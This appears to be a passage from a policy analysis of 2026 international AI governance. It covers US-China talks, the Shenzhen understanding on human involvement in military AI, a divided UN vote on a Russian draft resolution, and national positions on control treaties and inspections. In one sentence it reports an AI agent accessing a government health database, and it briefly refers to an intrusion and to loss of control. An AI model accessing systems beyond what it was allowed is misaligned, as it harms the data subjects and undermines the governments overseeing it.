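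VOA expected the next round to take place around the November summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Shenzhen, China. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met there, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the channel's details in the coming days. A Sputnik headline that month, "US, China Launch New AI Dialogue", suggests that the round went ahead. Bessent described prompt warnings about serious incidents, but both "prompt" and "serious" would still need to be defined before anyone could identify a breach.

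### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He described the agreement in two ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

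The first version could cover a single drone's choice of target, while the second might leave that choice to a machine if a person had approved the wider operation. Neither specifies what the person must do, so an officer who approves a list of targets without time to examine it counts as "involved" despite having little control.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, shares the concern behind the agreement. He told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He also said that few concrete scenarios show how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide where a person must intervene.

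The Chinese account differs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because the quoted passage isn't limited to military operations. But it presents human control as something Xi urged, not something the two presidents had agreed on.

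According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

An agreement can be legally binding without a text. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a spoken assurance by Norway's foreign minister about Greenland bound his country, but in that case a written record showed what he had said. For the 2026 agreement, the public has one American official's description in a television interview and a Chinese summary that doesn't match it. A government accused of breaking the agreement could plausibly reply that it had promised something else.

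Trump also addressed the APEC leaders on 19 November. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said governments had to be "very careful" in managing its "bad elements", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The two positions are compatible if he means that each country should manage its own risks, or that two leaders may reach an understanding without giving any institution authority over them.

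Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, states postponed UN discussion of rules for AI-based weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which cites the Russian newspaper Vzglyad.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said China was ordering few.

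These restrictions affect treaty design because stopping chip exports is one of the easiest penalties for a treaty to impose. If China already receives few chips, losing them would do it little harm. The United States might instead offer to relax its restrictions in return for inspections, but it would then give up part of the advantage they are meant to protect. Bessent treated the understanding on military AI and the competition for AI supremacy as separate matters.

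### A divided vote at the UN

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records statements of support from the EU and the Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States called for a recorded vote on the panel and, "with sovereignty in mind", strongly objected to its establishment in that form, according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by a large majority, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

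The first Global Dialogue followed in the summer. Organisers consulted governments, companies and other groups for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If negotiators want most governments to join a control treaty, they will probably have to offer that help as well.

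On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft resolution from Russia in support of the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The draft also calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. None of the reported provisions would require anyone to keep an AI system under control or allow inspections.

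The committee voted 79 to 57 in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik and other Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 delegations, and the EconoTimes article reports totals of 183 and 184 for two other drafts. The General Assembly is due to consider the text in December. If delegations vote the same way, it will pass by a simple majority, because abstentions don't count.

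Only 43 per cent of the delegations taking part voted for the draft, though Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, claimed afterwards that most delegations did not believe the objectors' arguments.

The vote is also a poor measure of how many governments want AI under control. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, though none of them had signed the Call for Control at its launch. Norway, which helped to lead the Call, voted against, as did Japan, Switzerland and Paraguay. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed it properly. Britain said that the text lacked consensus, and the United States said that the text favoured particular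 technologies and approaches.

Russia replied that its draft would not duplicate existing work. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. An international agency for AGI would face the same problem. If poorer states could not afford to send experts, the richest members would interpret most of the inspection reports.

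### The American case against international control

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that talks between governments must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. The US delegation also opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

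The argument about responsibility is a serious one. A national regulator can enter a laboratory, revoke a licence and ask a court to enforce its orders, and voters can punish a government that runs the regulator badly. An international agency has no police and answers to governments that may want different things. If states relied on it to find every danger, each might neglect its own supervision. The draft clauses in earlier sections partly meet this objection, because national authorities would still license and halt systems and the agency would only check whether they had done so properly.

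Trump mainly argues that international rules could destroy the technology's potential. A badly drafted treaty could block useful systems, and it would be hard to amend if important members disagreed. But his opposition to "anything to control" the technology goes beyond that concern, since it could rule out even a shutdown test that didn't affect a system's ordinary use.

The US government also sees its lead as protection. Bessent called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead might help American companies find and fix weaknesses first, but it offers much less protection against an accident in an American laboratory, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

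The American position also fits poorly with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that would probably win even if both sides paused has the least reason to race. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else. His government may think loss of control very unlikely, doubt that China would really pause, or doubt that a pause would preserve the lead. Inspections could ease the doubt about whether China would pause, but they would not persuade a government that saw no serious danger.

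The White House Accord provides for an external auditor, so the United States does not reject outside checks on AI companies in principle. But foreign governments would have no part in that audit, which is the difficulty for a treaty.

### China's case for rules under the UN

At the Security Council, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help "some major powers" try to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews. Xi had used gentler language. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards during his White House visit, and he repeated the appeal in Shenzhen.

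China's case is partly about fairness. People everywhere may suffer if a powerful system escapes control, so the countries that build such systems should not write the rules alone. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, which gives Kenya or Indonesia more influence than it would have in a deal between the United States and China. The Group of 77 and China made a similar argument in 2025, when it demanded the "full inclusion of developing countries" in decisions about AI.

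China would also gain from rules that slowed the leading country, and many governments that want cheaper access to AI are likely to support it at the UN. Self-interest doesn't make China's argument wrong, and the United States has an equally obvious interest in avoiding limits. But other states can't tell from China's support for UN rules what it would let inspectors see. The reported remarks by Fu and Xi include no offer to open Chinese laboratories, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization has no reported inspections.

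A General Assembly vote could not settle the matter because it would produce only a recommendation. China could show that it wants more than a recommendation by proposing a treaty with inspections and naming the Chinese sites that would be inspected.

### The middle powers' case for an institution

AI systems built abroad can harm countries that have no leading AI developer. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. He had signed the Call for Control two days earlier. An institution that shared incident reports would give countries like Australia a source of information other than the company responsible, and shared evaluators would help governments that cannot test advanced models themselves.

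France, which chaired the Security Council that month, argued that AI spreads expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people can use for peaceful or harmful purposes. On this view, advanced AI is a matter of international peace and security and would therefore fall within the Council's responsibilities. That would matter for enforcement, because the Council can impose binding sanctions. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions, so the Council could probably act more easily against a middle power than against either of the countries where most leading developers are based.

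An institution founded by the Call's signatories would at first have few leading laboratories to inspect. It could still collect incident reports, develop tests and practise inspections in its members' data centres. This experience would be useful if the United States or China joined later. The two countries might never join, and the signatories might spend money on an institution that could not inspect the most dangerous systems. Starting with incident reports would limit that cost, because the reports would be useful even if the institution never gained more powers.

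### Agreement without consent to be checked

The table puts the four questions to each outcome.

| Outcome | Who owes the duty? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Nobody; companies and governments receive requests | Test models, share incident reports, explore creating an institution | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue and channel, 25 September | The two governments | Hold talks and set up a channel; no agreed trigger reported | No outside body reported | No penalty reported |
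| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | The two governments, on Bessent's account | Involve a person in major military operations | Nobody reported | No penalty reported |
| Russian draft resolution, 24 November | States, without legal force | Respect human rights, widen access, prevent monopolies | No inspections reported | No penalty |

American and Chinese leaders both say that people should remain in charge of at least some uses of AI, and the Call's signatories say the same of AI in general. Their agreement gives negotiators a shared aim, but it doesn't give inspectors access to data centres. A government can sincerely support human control and still refuse inspections because it fears espionage, distrusts the inspectors or wants to protect its lead, and further declarations would not remove any of these reasons.

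Washington and Beijing could take a smaller step first. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be a good sign. Each government could check part of what the other declared without inspecting sites abroad. For example, if a Chinese notice gave the time and method of an intrusion into an American network, American engineers could compare it with their own records, and a match would give Washington some reason to believe the next notice.
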